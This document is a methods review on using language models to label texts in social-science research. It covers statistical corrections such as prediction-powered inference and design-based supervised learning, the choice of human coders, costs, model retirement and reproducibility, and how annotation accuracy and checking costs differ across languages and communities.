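Kathirgamalingam and colleagues recommend "inclusive annotation", which means recruiting coders who have experienced or are aware of what they are coding. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* that raters who identify with the people a comment discusses can give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters.

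Recruiting these coders achieves little if a majority vote then discards their labels. If one coder in ten belongs to the group that a post attacks, a random panel of three will have a majority from that group less than 3 per cent of the time. Using a model may have the same effect. Researchers at Caltech, who tested nine models on five datasets related to toxicity, warn that a model's existing concept of toxicity may bias its labels towards the majority's interpretation and away from the definition in the prompt.

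Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that giving every view equal weight suits a task like judging sentiment but not hate speech, because it treats all positions on racism and sexism as equally valid. They think researchers have confused hate with offence. Whether a remark offended someone depends on that person, but a researcher can define hate speech without relying on how each reader feels.

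The right coders therefore depend on the research question. A study of how threatened a minority feels by online comments needs labels from members of that minority. A study of whether newspapers broke a press code needs coders who know the code, and their feelings about an article are irrelevant. When the choice of coders is disputable, the researcher can repeat the analysis with each group's labels. If a finding appears with only one group's labels, the researcher should report it as a finding about how that group reads the texts.

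### A range for ambiguous texts

Some texts may remain ambiguous under even the best codebook. For such cases, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 texts clearly have a feature, 750 clearly lack it and 100 could reasonably go either way. The prevalence is 15 per cent if none of the ambiguous texts counts and 25 per cent if all of them do, so the researcher reports that range.

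Ranges can also be used to compare groups. Suppose one group's prevalence is between 15 and 25 per cent, depending on how the ambiguous texts are labelled. If a second group's range is 30 to 36 per cent, its prevalence is at least 5 points higher, whichever labels those texts receive. If the second group's range is 18 to 24 per cent, its prevalence could be anywhere from 9 points higher to 7 points lower, so the data don't show which group has more of the feature.

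Finding every ambiguous text by hand would defeat the purpose of using a model. Nakamura and colleagues instead have several models label every text and treat strong disagreement among them as a provisional sign of ambiguity. People then read a random sample to correct the models' count. Suppose the models flag 80 of 1,000 texts, and people find four more ambiguous texts in a sample of 200 than the models flagged there. Each of those four represents five texts in the full collection, so the corrected estimate is 80 + 4 × 5 = 100.

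The team applied the method to the study of climate security, which used 4,525 passages from speeches at the United Nations to examine which countries present climate change as a security issue. The study's definition combines the language of existential threat with a role for the Security Council. One speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Council, and it is unclear how to label that passage under the definition. The researchers read 200 passages and judged 24 to be ambiguous. Different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Methods that assume correct human labels gave much narrower intervals because they allow only one right answer per passage.

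These bounds account for ambiguity, but they are often too wide to be useful because they allow for the possibility that every ambiguous text belongs in the same category. They also depend on someone deciding which texts are ambiguous, and in this application one researcher made the final decisions. The bounds do not account for prejudice that all readers share, because a message that every reader wrongly considers hostile will look unambiguous and will not widen the range.

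### What human review can still contribute

*AI and Research Methods* (2026) places more weight on construct validity as human labels become less secure as a standard. People still have to decide what the concept means and whether an unusual reading of it is defensible. In Nakamura and colleagues' procedure, people first code a small random sample and revise the codebook, then read the texts on which models disagree. Reading those texts is an efficient way to find vague rules. To find mistakes that all the models make, people also need to read a random sample of texts on which the models agree, drawn from each group of speakers.

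Human labels can also reveal differential error without being correct. For any text,

model label − human label = model error − human error

If the average difference between the model's labels and the coders' labels varies between groups of speakers, then the average error of the model, the coders or both must vary too. The regressions on the Rohingya interviews can be read as showing that the models, the sociologists or both treated some parents' answers differently from others'. To find out which, coders who know the community can reread the disputed answers without knowing which label came from the model. If the difference does not vary between groups, the model and the coders may both be unbiased, or they may share the same bias. Swapping names or dialects in the text is a better way to tell these two cases apart.

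A second independent coder helps separate human error from model error. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a study of advertising, treats both human and model labels as noisy measurements and uses a second rater to estimate the relationship that error-free labels would show. The method depends on assumptions about the raters' independence. It also becomes harder to use when people are unreliable, which is when a model is most likely to be better than they are. If researchers publish each coder's labels instead of only the majority's choice, others can check how far the result depends on who coded the text.

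## Combining human and model labels to correct an estimate

Researchers can use human labels to correct a study's estimate, as well as to decide whether a model is good enough. The model labels every text, and people label a random sample of the same texts. Researchers then use the model's average error on the sample to work out how far its errors have moved the estimate, and subtract that amount. Economists have used similar corrections for decades, and statisticians have developed several versions for AI-generated labels since 2023.

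### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the simplest version, which estimates a percentage or an average:

corrected estimate = average of the model's labels − average label error in the human-labelled sample

As before, a false positive counts as +1 and a miss as −1. In the two-group example, the model labels 27.6 per cent of group B's texts as having a feature that only 20 per cent have. If people label 300 randomly chosen texts from group B, a typical sample contains about 29 false positives and 6 misses, so the average error is (29 − 6) / 300, or about 7.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 27.6 per cent gives 20 per cent, the true figure.

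The corrected estimate has two sources of uncertainty, the sample of errors and the larger collection of model labels:

standard error = √(variance of label errors / number of human labels + variance of model labels / number of model labels)

For group B, the standard error is √(0.110/300 + 0.200/5,000), or about 2.0 percentage points. The 300 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.160/300), or about 2.3 points. Reaching 2.0 points without the model would take about 390 human labels, so adding the model's labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding 90 human labels would.

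That is a modest improvement from 5,000 labels, and running the model on more texts would barely increase it. With five million model labels, the standard error would still be 1.9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels.

Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator and used it long before language models existed. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians and regression coefficients, and showed that it needs no assumptions about how the model makes predictions. They do assume that the model is independent of the human-labelled sample, which is another reason not to use the texts in that sample to improve the prompt.

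The correction must also match the study's comparison. If the researcher pooled equal samples from both groups, the average error would be 4.8 points. Subtracting 4.8 from both groups' figures gives 17.2 per cent for group A and 22.8 per cent for group B. This corrects the overall prevalence but leaves the false gap of 5.6 points. To remove the gap, the researcher has to subtract each group's own average error, which is 2.0 points for group A and 7.6 for group B.

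### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a more flexible method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that use the label as the outcome in a regression. It replaces each text's label with a corrected one:

corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

The prediction is the estimated probability that a human would label the text "yes". A separate statistical model, fitted to the human-labelled texts, calculates it from the language model's label and other information, such as the speaker's group. R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they did not. π is the text's chance of being chosen for human labelling.

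In group B, 900 of the model's 1,380 "yes" labels are right, so the prediction for those texts is about 0.65. The prediction for texts labelled "no" is about 0.03. If the researcher draws 300 of the 5,000 texts at random to check, π is 0.06. A text that the model labelled "yes" and nobody checked gets a corrected label of 0.65. If somebody checked it and labelled it "no", it gets 0.65 + (0 − 0.65)/0.06, or about −10.2.

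A label of −10.2 has no meaning for a single text, and researchers can't use the method to identify which posts contain hate speech. But the corrected labels average out to the right figure across many texts, because each checked text represents about 17 texts in the collection. The researcher runs the planned regression on the corrected labels as if they were true labels.

For the sampling, the method requires only that π be known and above zero for every text. Since R equals 1 with probability π, the average of R/π is 1. The second part of the formula therefore cancels the prediction on average, leaving only the human label. This holds even if the language model is badly biased or the prediction is poor. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it in large samples.

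Egami and colleagues divide the collection into five parts and make the predictions for each part using human-labelled texts from the other four. This prevents a text's human label from influencing the prediction for that text.

For group B, this method would reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points, making the estimate as precise as one from about 550 human labels alone, though it uses only 300. It does better than simple subtraction because it counts a positive model label as 0.65 instead of 1, to reflect that about a third of those labels are wrong. The same step could help with texts that a model refuses to label. The researcher can treat a refusal as a third kind of answer and keep those texts in the analysis, provided that people label some of them.

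### Results on 18 datasets

Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on one regression and 17 estimates of how common a set of categories was. The regression used 10,000 bills from the US Congress and related whether a bill concerned the economy to its sponsor's party, ideology and chamber. GPT-3's labels alone gave biased estimates. Design-based supervised learning and human labels alone both gave valid confidence intervals. On a balanced set of bills, the corrected estimates had a typical error 14 per cent smaller than those from human labels alone, or 31 per cent smaller when GPT-3 had seen five examples.

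The other 17 datasets came from Ziems and colleagues. Each has about 500 texts, which Flan-UL2 labelled. The table gives results for four of them when people labelled 100 texts. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Typical error, model alone | Typical error, humans alone | Typical error, corrected | Corrected intervals containing the true share |
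|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 96% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 94% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 95% |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 94% |

The correction removed even very large biases, such as the one for toxicity. But the model's toxicity labels were so inaccurate that they added almost no information. With the model's labels added, the 100 human labels were as informative as about 135 human labels alone for misinformation, and about 104 for toxicity.

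For emotions, the uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth on average than the corrected ones. A researcher could not have known this without human labels, and the uncorrected intervals were still too narrow.

Very small samples are riskier. Ziems and colleagues report that with only 25 human labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value more than 86 per cent of the time on every task. That is impressive for so few labels, but a 95 per cent interval should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

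### How much weight to give the model

Simple subtraction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Suppose that only 2 per cent of group B's texts had the feature and the model still had a false positive rate of 12 per cent. With 300 human labels, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points for the corrected estimate and 0.8 points for the human labels alone. The corrected estimate would be about as precise as one based on 50 human labels without the model.

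A later refinement of prediction-powered inference avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 when calculating both the overall average and the errors. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives simple subtraction. The researcher chooses the weight that minimises the estimated uncertainty. In the example with the rare feature, the best weight is about 0.12, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 330 human labels alone, instead of the 300 actually used.

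*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) combines this weighting with a better way to choose which texts people label. In its method, called confidence-driven inference, the model labels each text and then outputs a probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, a program learns how these probabilities relate to actual errors and makes texts with larger expected errors more likely to be selected. Each human-labelled text is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

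They tested the method with GPT-4o and 500 human labels on five estimates, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The gains below are increases in the effective number of human labels, so a gain of 30 per cent makes 500 labels as informative as 650.

| Quantity estimated | Model-only intervals containing the true value | Gain with a random sample and full weight | Gain with confidence-driven inference |
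|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | −17% | +30% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 69% | −8% | +319% |
| Link between affirming words and concern about global warming | 0% | +14% | +103% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 2% | +21% | +30% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 90% | +61% | +64% |

Confidence-driven intervals contained the true value at least 91 per cent of the time. In the global warming task, using GPT-4o's labels alone reversed the direction of the estimated relationship, even though the model agreed with people more closely on that task than on politeness or political bias.

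The comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing texts by confidence from that of adjusting the weight. The adjustment probably explains why the losses on politeness disappeared, since the method can always set the weight to 0.

Choosing texts for human coding by the model's confidence could also make the estimate less precise when errors differ between groups. If the model misreads one group's dialect with high confidence, human coders will label few of those texts, and each one they label will get a large weight. The estimate would remain unbiased, but it could vary a great deal from one sample to the next. Sampling some texts from each group regardless of confidence would limit this variation.

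Researchers may also gain precision by keeping the model's probability for each label, rather than only the label it chose. A label of "yes" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the full set of probabilities contained extra information about human judgements and could make corrected regressions more efficient, even if the probabilities were not perfectly calibrated.

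Researchers cannot easily predict which correction will work best. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets, using labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone, regardless of how many human labels it used. The researchers could not find the cause, and agreement between the model and the experts did not predict the poor result. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

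### Two regressions and a subtraction

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, a framework for economists revised in December 2025, give a version that needs only ordinary linear regression. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the explanatory variables, then regresses the label errors on the same variables in the human-labelled sample, and subtracts:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from the model's labels − coefficient from the label errors

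Ashwin and colleagues used the same regression of label errors to test whether errors depended on who was speaking. Here it also measures the size of the correction. In the two-group example, both regressions give a gap of 5.6 points on average, so the corrected gap is zero.

This works only when the label is the outcome. If the label is an explanatory variable, its errors can both rescale the coefficient and add a separate bias, so the researcher needs a more complicated correction.

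Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on congressional bills that trained people had sorted by topic. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 and estimated how a bill's topic related to a characteristic of its sponsor. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, characteristic, prompt and model, with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. Most uncorrected coefficients were substantially biased. The corrected coefficients were close to unbiased, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. In every combination, the corrected coefficients also had a smaller average squared error than those estimated from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

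Correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by trying many prompts. In this team's study of financial headlines, uncorrected coefficients differed in sign across prompts and models. With correction, every combination of prompt and model estimates the same quantity, the coefficient that human labels for the whole collection would give. The corrected estimates still vary by chance, so a researcher could report the most convenient one, but they vary much less than the uncorrected estimates.

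### When the model has seen the texts before

A correction could go wrong if the model saw some of the texts during training. Suppose a researcher measures a model's errors on a famous dataset whose human labels are online, then applies the correction to private interviews. The model may have memorised the published labels, in which case its measured error would be lower than its error on the interviews.

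Ludwig and colleagues show that such training leakage does not bias an estimate if the researcher analyses the entire collection or a random sample of it. Texts from the training data may still be easier for the model to label, but they are no more common in the sample than in the full collection.

The condition is harder to meet when a researcher asks a model to predict an outcome from a text. The team gave GPT-4o the descriptions of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right about the House of Representatives 91.2 per cent of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 92.6 per cent of the time, because only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed the House.

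When the team gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description, it completed 344 of them word for word, which is clear evidence that it had seen some of the bills. Telling it to ignore information from after the bill's introduction only reduced the number to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

To test predictions about future texts, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model with fixed, published weights and texts that appeared after its release. Confidential documents also work if they have never been public. Commercial models are less suitable because their developers do not disclose the training data and may keep updating the models.

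### A comparison of 21 remedies

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues tested how well such methods prevent wrong conclusions. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by low model confidence, or with a program that predicted the model's errors. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with uncorrected model labels, or combined the two with a correction. For the methods that used a model, they picked one at random, used GPT-4o, or took whichever model did best on the human-labelled texts. These choices gave 21 methods.

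Mixing human labels with model labels without a correction helped little. The mixed labels produced a significant difference in 30 to 38 per cent of cases where the full set of human labels showed none. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this rate to about 10 per cent. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to about the expected 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially.

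However, the corrections missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable, as the two-group example shows. With 5,000 texts per group, the standard error of the uncorrected gap is only about 0.9 points because it ignores labelling errors. After simple subtraction with 300 human labels per group, it is 2.5 points, so the corrected test would detect a real gap of 5 points only about half the time.

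More surprisingly, human labels alone did better than the corrections. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed differences and reduced the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20 per cent. In theory, a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as human labels alone, and in the simulations by Ludwig and colleagues it was more precise.

The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Ludwig and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it fell on the right side of a significance threshold. Many of the datasets in the comparison of remedies were also small, and the human labels could cover up to 70 per cent of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little. Instability of the kind that Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found may also have contributed.

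A researcher who can afford 1,000 human labels should therefore analyse them on their own first. If the corrected estimate is more precise than the human-only estimate and roughly agrees with it, the model labels have helped. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, there is probably an error in the sampling or the calculation. Baumann and colleagues found that adding labels from a strong model can reduce the overall risk when only a few human labels are available.

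### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections move the estimate towards what human annotators would have found if they had labelled everything. If the annotators are wrong in a consistent direction, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same direction.

Letting reviewers see the model's labels can make the correction too small. In the earlier example, reviewers fixed only a quarter of the model's mistakes. They would measure group B's average error as 1.9 points instead of 7.6, so the correction would lower the estimate only from 27.6 per cent to 25.7 per cent.

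Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated studies in which two error-prone coders labelled about a tenth of 50,000 items. When they used the coders' majority label as the standard for design-based supervised learning, none of the 95 per cent intervals contained the true coefficient in the three scenarios. Combining the two coders' labels did not solve the problem because both coders tended to misjudge the same difficult items.

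Their remedy is to have experts judge a random subset of the texts that the coders labelled. The researcher uses the experts' decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's. The experts can concentrate on texts where the coders disagreed, but they must also judge some where the coders agreed, to catch mistakes that both coders made.

In the simulations, the intervals from the two-layer correction contained the true value 94 to 96 per cent of the time. Chew and Williams also tested the method on about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments, estimating how personal attacks related to whether the editor was logged in. The target coefficient was −1.42. On average, the ordinary correction using the coders' majority label was off by 0.33, and the two-layer correction was off by 0.01. The target came from a separate panel of crowd workers, so the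 test shows that the method can recover that panel's judgement, which may differ from the truth.

The method cannot correct the experts' own labels, so if the experts share a prejudice with the coders and the model, it stays in the estimate. The method also does not settle how to handle a text with several defensible labels, a problem that ambiguity-aware bounds address.

Egami and Shin propose a correction that needs no trusted labels. It infers the error rates of several imperfect sets of labels from the pattern of agreement among them. The labels may be biased and differ in accuracy, but their errors must be independent given the true label and known characteristics of the text and the study. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that language models can meet this kind of assumption, because the models' training data overlap so much. Adjusting for a speaker's dialect would help if each model mislabeled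 different texts in that dialect, but if they all mislabeled the same texts, the method would treat their agreement as accuracy.

### Samples that leave people out

A correction can also fail when the human labels are perfect but come from the wrong texts. If the researcher measured the error in group A and applied it to group B, the estimate for group B would be 25.6 per cent instead of 20. The same problem can happen when coders choose the texts that look easiest, or when a project reuses human labels from an earlier year and people now talk about the topic differently.

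Weights can correct for an uneven sample only if the researcher knows each text's chance of selection. Chew and Williams advise recording these chances along with the labels, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. If nobody on the team can read one of the languages in the collection, texts in that language have zero chance of selection. The researcher then has no evidence about the model's errors in that language, and results from the other languages cannot provide it.

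Small groups cause a similar problem even in a properly drawn sample. Suppose a group wrote 2 per cent of a collection and the model mislabels its texts at the same rates as group B's. A random sample of 300 texts would include about six from this group, and the standard error of the group's corrected percentage would be about 14 points. Nearly half the time, the model would have labelled all six texts correctly. The researcher would then make no correction and might report a very narrow interval around the wrong figure.

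If the group wrote thousands of texts, the researcher can sample them at a higher rate for human labeling and adjust the weights accordingly. If it wrote only 200, people can label all of them, and the researcher no longer needs the model for that group.

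## Whether automated annotation narrows or widens inequities in research

Correcting a model's labels requires human labels, which some teams can get far more easily than others. This complicates the popular argument that cheap annotation makes research fairer. Its effect on fairness depends on who can afford to study large collections of text, whose words are labeled accurately, and who pays for people to check the labels.

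### Who can afford the research

Comparing political parties' positions used to be very expensive. The Manifesto Project, which labels party manifestos, and a similar project on policy agendas spent millions of dollars over decades on hundreds of trained coders. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) tried to get comparable data by applying language models to 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Three commercial models each wrote short English summaries of every party's position on six issues, such as immigration. Each model then scored all three models' summaries on a seven-point scale.

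On most issues, the models' average scores correlated with country specialists' ratings at 0.87 to 0.92. Ratings from two separate panels of specialists would typically correlate at about 0.90, so the models did about as well as anyone could expect. They did worse on decentralisation, probably because parties that oppose it rarely say so in their manifestos.

Benoit and colleagues conclude that scholars can now do sophisticated text analysis "regardless of their geographic locations or funding constraints". Junior researchers with little money could create the data they need instead of relying on old datasets. In a later summary for the journal, Benoit and colleagues put the cost of such an analysis at "hundreds, not millions of dollars".

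Recent prices support the claim about cost. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had people and models decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, people in general or one specific person.

| Who labelled the texts | Study | Cost per 1,000 texts |
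|---|---|---|
| Local students | Hartmann | $688 |
| Crowd workers | Hartmann | $410, or $933 per 1,000 usable labels |
| Crowd workers | Hakimi and colleagues | $83 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hakimi and colleagues | about $1 |

The two tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Hartmann's crowd workers cost more than twice as much per usable label because 23 of the 41 did work too poor to use.

Hartmann gives no price for the models and warns against assuming that the price reflects what they cost to run. AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss, so a university running the same models on its own machines would pay more. If the companies raise their prices, projects that budgeted for today's rates could become unaffordable.

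Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, estimate that labelling several million texts with leading models costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. They tested a cheaper kind, the decision model, which chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives a confidence score but writes no text. The commercial version, Jev, typically cost 44 times less than the best language model for each task, but its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was typically about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

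A team can label texts with Jev first and send only those with low confidence scores to a language model. This matched or beat the language model alone at a quarter to half of the cost. But when the task was to judge empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave high confidence scores to labels that were little better than chance. A team that relied on those scores would have saved money but kept many wrong labels.

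All this shows that labels are cheap, but not that poorer researchers benefit. One test would be whether universities with small budgets produce a larger share of text analysis than they did before 2023. Benoit and colleagues tested accuracy and repeatability, with material support from a data science institute at the London School of Economics. They also had to pay for higher usage tiers to run their analysis, and although they call the sums modest, the same sums may be large for researchers elsewhere.

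### Open-weight models

Researchers can avoid depending on one company's prices by using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. These models have become very good. In Hartmann's test, the open-weight Kimi K3 was right 94.5 per cent of the time, more often than every other model and all but one of the 73 people. When Benoit and colleagues repeated their analysis with three open-weight models, the new scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.95.

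The choice of model can still affect the findings. When Hakimi and colleagues gave the same 25,974 comments to two models, GPT-5.2 labelled 22 per cent of them hostile to immigrants and the open-weight Qwen3.5 labelled 31 per cent. Only GPT-5.2 matched the human balance between false positives and misses. A team that chose the open-weight model to save money or protect privacy would have reported much more hostility.

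Running a downloaded model also takes hardware. Renting a suitable processor often costs between 50 cents and $1.50 an hour, according to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026), a chapter of a forthcoming book. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend models with 20 to 40 billion parameters as a good compromise, since those with 70 billion or more are difficult and expensive to run locally.

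*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) compared a local Qwen model with larger, company-hosted models. The hosted models labelled 64 stories in 10 to 30 minutes, for less than one yuan each. The local model needed about 38 hours and 50.61 yuan of processor time, and the study found smaller open models inadequate for this task. A researcher without a good computer may therefore find a hosted service both cheaper and better, but would then depend on it.

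A related dispute concerns what funders should pay for. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson want funders to treat access to commercial models as essential research infrastructure. Hartmann would prefer universities to host open-weight models. Hosting would give students and staff the same access regardless of their own budgets, but a university that cannot afford the hardware would not benefit.

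### Repeating a study after the model is gone

Companies regularly withdraw commercial models, and then nobody outside the company can run the same analysis. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical articles from 2022 to early 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most frequently used models. In 42 per cent of cases, the company had already withdrawn the model when the article appeared or planned to do so within two years.

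Social scientists use many of the same models. GPT-4, which Pangakis and colleagues tested on 27 annotation tasks, is scheduled to retire on 23 October 2026, according to Wolfrath and colleagues. Benoit and colleagues finished their article in July 2025. Two of the three commercial models in its original manifesto analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went out of service that September and October.

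Studies can be hard to reproduce for reasons other than model withdrawal. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started from 69 articles that used OpenAI's services, and the research team could reproduce only two of them, both partly. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to language models. But eight of the studies had not named the model they used, so keeping old models available would not have been enough to reproduce them.

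Open-weight models solve the problem only if someone keeps the files. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ran eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Anyone with the files could in principle still run those models, but the largest of the eight had 675 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer. Benoit and colleagues also rented computing power for their open models, but they downloaded and archived the files.

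Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a looser standard for replicating such work. Because a language model's output varies, they would run each analysis several times and report the spread of results. A replication would succeed if its results fell within margins set in advance, even if some labels changed. Benoit and colleagues would probably meet this standard on most issues. When they reran their analysis three months later with updated versions of the same models, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.92 or higher on five issues and at 0.69 on decentralisation.

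If the original model is gone, a researcher can still test whether other models give similar findings, but agreement between them is only partly reassuring. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used ten combinations of model and prompt to label tweets by members of the US Congress for incivility. Republicans appeared more uncivil than Democrats in all ten sets of labels, and the difference was significant in eight. In the expert labels, Democrats appeared more uncivil. If one of these models had disappeared, a researcher could have switched to another and confirmed a false result.

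RoBERTa, a small open model trained on human labels, gave an estimate close to the one from the expert labels. It is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time under fixed conditions. It would suit researchers with little money very well if it didn't need people to label its training texts.

### Whose words the labels get right

A wrong label can cause harm beyond the article itself if a government or aid agency acts on the findings. In Marston and colleagues' refugee study, some models labeled discrimination in access to treatment as a medical need.

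An agency interviews 9,000 people from a camp's majority group and 1,000 from a minority. Discrimination is the main problem for 2 per cent of the majority (180 people) and 30 per cent of the minority (300 people), so the true share among all interviewees is 4.8 per cent. The language model that annotates the interviews detects 80 per cent of these cases in the majority but only 20 per cent in the minority, whose members describe the problem less directly. It records the cases it misses as medical needs.

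Although the labels would be 97 per cent accurate, the agency would report discrimination at 2.0 per cent. If it funds responses only to problems that affect at least 3 per cent of people, it would do nothing about discrimination and might send more medicine to a clinic that still turns the minority away.

For this outcome to occur, the agency would have to rely on the labels without other evidence, such as complaints or clinic visits, and the error would have to be large enough to change the decision. The labelling errors are real, but neither of the refugee studies documents such a case, so harm to aid recipients is only a plausible prediction. Marston and colleagues used invented transcripts, so nobody's aid depended on the labels. Ashwin and colleagues compared regression results but did not examine any decision based on them.

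Leaving people's answers unread also does harm. Without automation, two-thirds of the interviews in the Rohingya study would have contributed nothing to the estimates. Even the study's small classifier needed hundreds of coded interviews, which many projects lack.

Language models also let researchers annotate texts in languages they cannot read. Benoit and colleagues regard the model's English summaries of manifestos as a safeguard, because a person can inspect the reasons for a score and easily notice when the score does not fit the summary. But a model that misreads a manifesto will write a misleading summary, and only somebody who knows the original language will notice.

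Hakimi and colleagues suggest that models may help where qualified annotators are scarce, as they are for many languages. Their experiment did not test this, because it was in German, a language with plenty of annotators and training data. Zaghouani gives a reason for caution. Sukiennik and colleagues assessed ten models across 20 countries and found that the models' answers to questions about values fitted the United States best, wherever the developer was based. Answering such questions is a different task from labelling, but a model with American assumptions could easily apply them when labelling an interview from elsewhere.

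The alternative to a model is often a small sample coded by people. If they code 400 randomly chosen answers correctly, the researcher can estimate how common a view is to within about 5 percentage points. Coding 400 short texts would cost $275 at the rate Hartmann paid students. A sample of 400 is too small for studying rare statements, dozens of small groups or changes from month to month, so automation offers the most for those projects.

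### Who pays for the checking

Zaghouani points out that researchers turn to language models because they cannot get enough expert labels in some languages and cultures, but they need expert labels from those same languages and cultures to check and correct the models. A research team can hire coders for English tweets within hours but may struggle to find two for interviews in a language with few trained coders.

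Small communities face a further disadvantage, because the number of texts that people must check does not shrink in proportion to the collection. Detecting the false gap of 5.6 points in the earlier two-group example takes about 425 human-labelled texts per group. If each group has only 500 texts, detection still takes about 230 per group, nearly half the texts. The table uses GPT-5.2's price in Hakimi and colleagues' study and Hartmann's rate for students, and assumes that one person labels each text.

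| | 5,000 texts per group | 500 texts per group |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels for every text | $11 | $1 |
| Human labels for the check | $584 | $316 |
| Human labels for every text, without a model | $6,875 | $688 |
| Saving from using the model | 91% | 54% |

Automation therefore saves the most for researchers who already have huge collections. Checking makes up nearly all the remaining cost in both cases, so even a free model would hardly reduce it. The students' rate is also optimistic for a language with few qualified coders.

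Real projects show a similar imbalance. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on human annotation. Judging by the hours they paid for, roughly $250 of this went on the 1,200 comments used to evaluate the classifiers, each of which had to be read by three or six people. They spent $28, about a ninth as much, to label the whole collection with GPT-5.2. They conclude that people remain essential as evaluators, even if model labels can replace human ones for training.

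Cheap model labels also do not always make up for a shortage of expert ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera corrected the estimates from the congressional tweets with design-based supervised learning, assuming that experts had labelled only a tenth of the tweets. Compared with using the expert labels alone, adding model labels made the confidence interval 20 per cent wider with the best set and 84 per cent wider with the worst. Combining three open-weight models brought the interval down to about the same width as with expert labels alone. For that question, a team with few expert labels would have gained no precision from the models.

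Researchers who study well-covered places have another advantage, because somebody has often already paid for the reference data. Benoit and colleagues could validate their scores against decades of expert surveys, in which a dozen or more specialists rated the typical party. A scholar studying parties that no survey covers could get scores just as cheaply but would have to recruit specialists to check them.

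Some teams save time by having people review the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch. In the Mandarin study, this cut the work from an estimated 69 hours to 24, including about 21 hours of human review. That is a large saving for a small team, but reviewers tend to anchor on the labels they see, so the teams with the least money may end up with the checks least able to reveal bias.

Zaghouani proposes three levels of checking to suit different budgets. At the cheapest level, which takes a few hours, the researcher tries at least three versions of the prompt, compares the model's labels across languages on as few as 20 matching texts, and reads some of its explanations for signs of cultural misunderstanding. At the middle level, at least two native speakers per language also label 100 texts, and the researcher runs tests that replace culturally specific names and terms with Western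 ones. At the most demanding level, the researcher compares the model's answers with national surveys of values.

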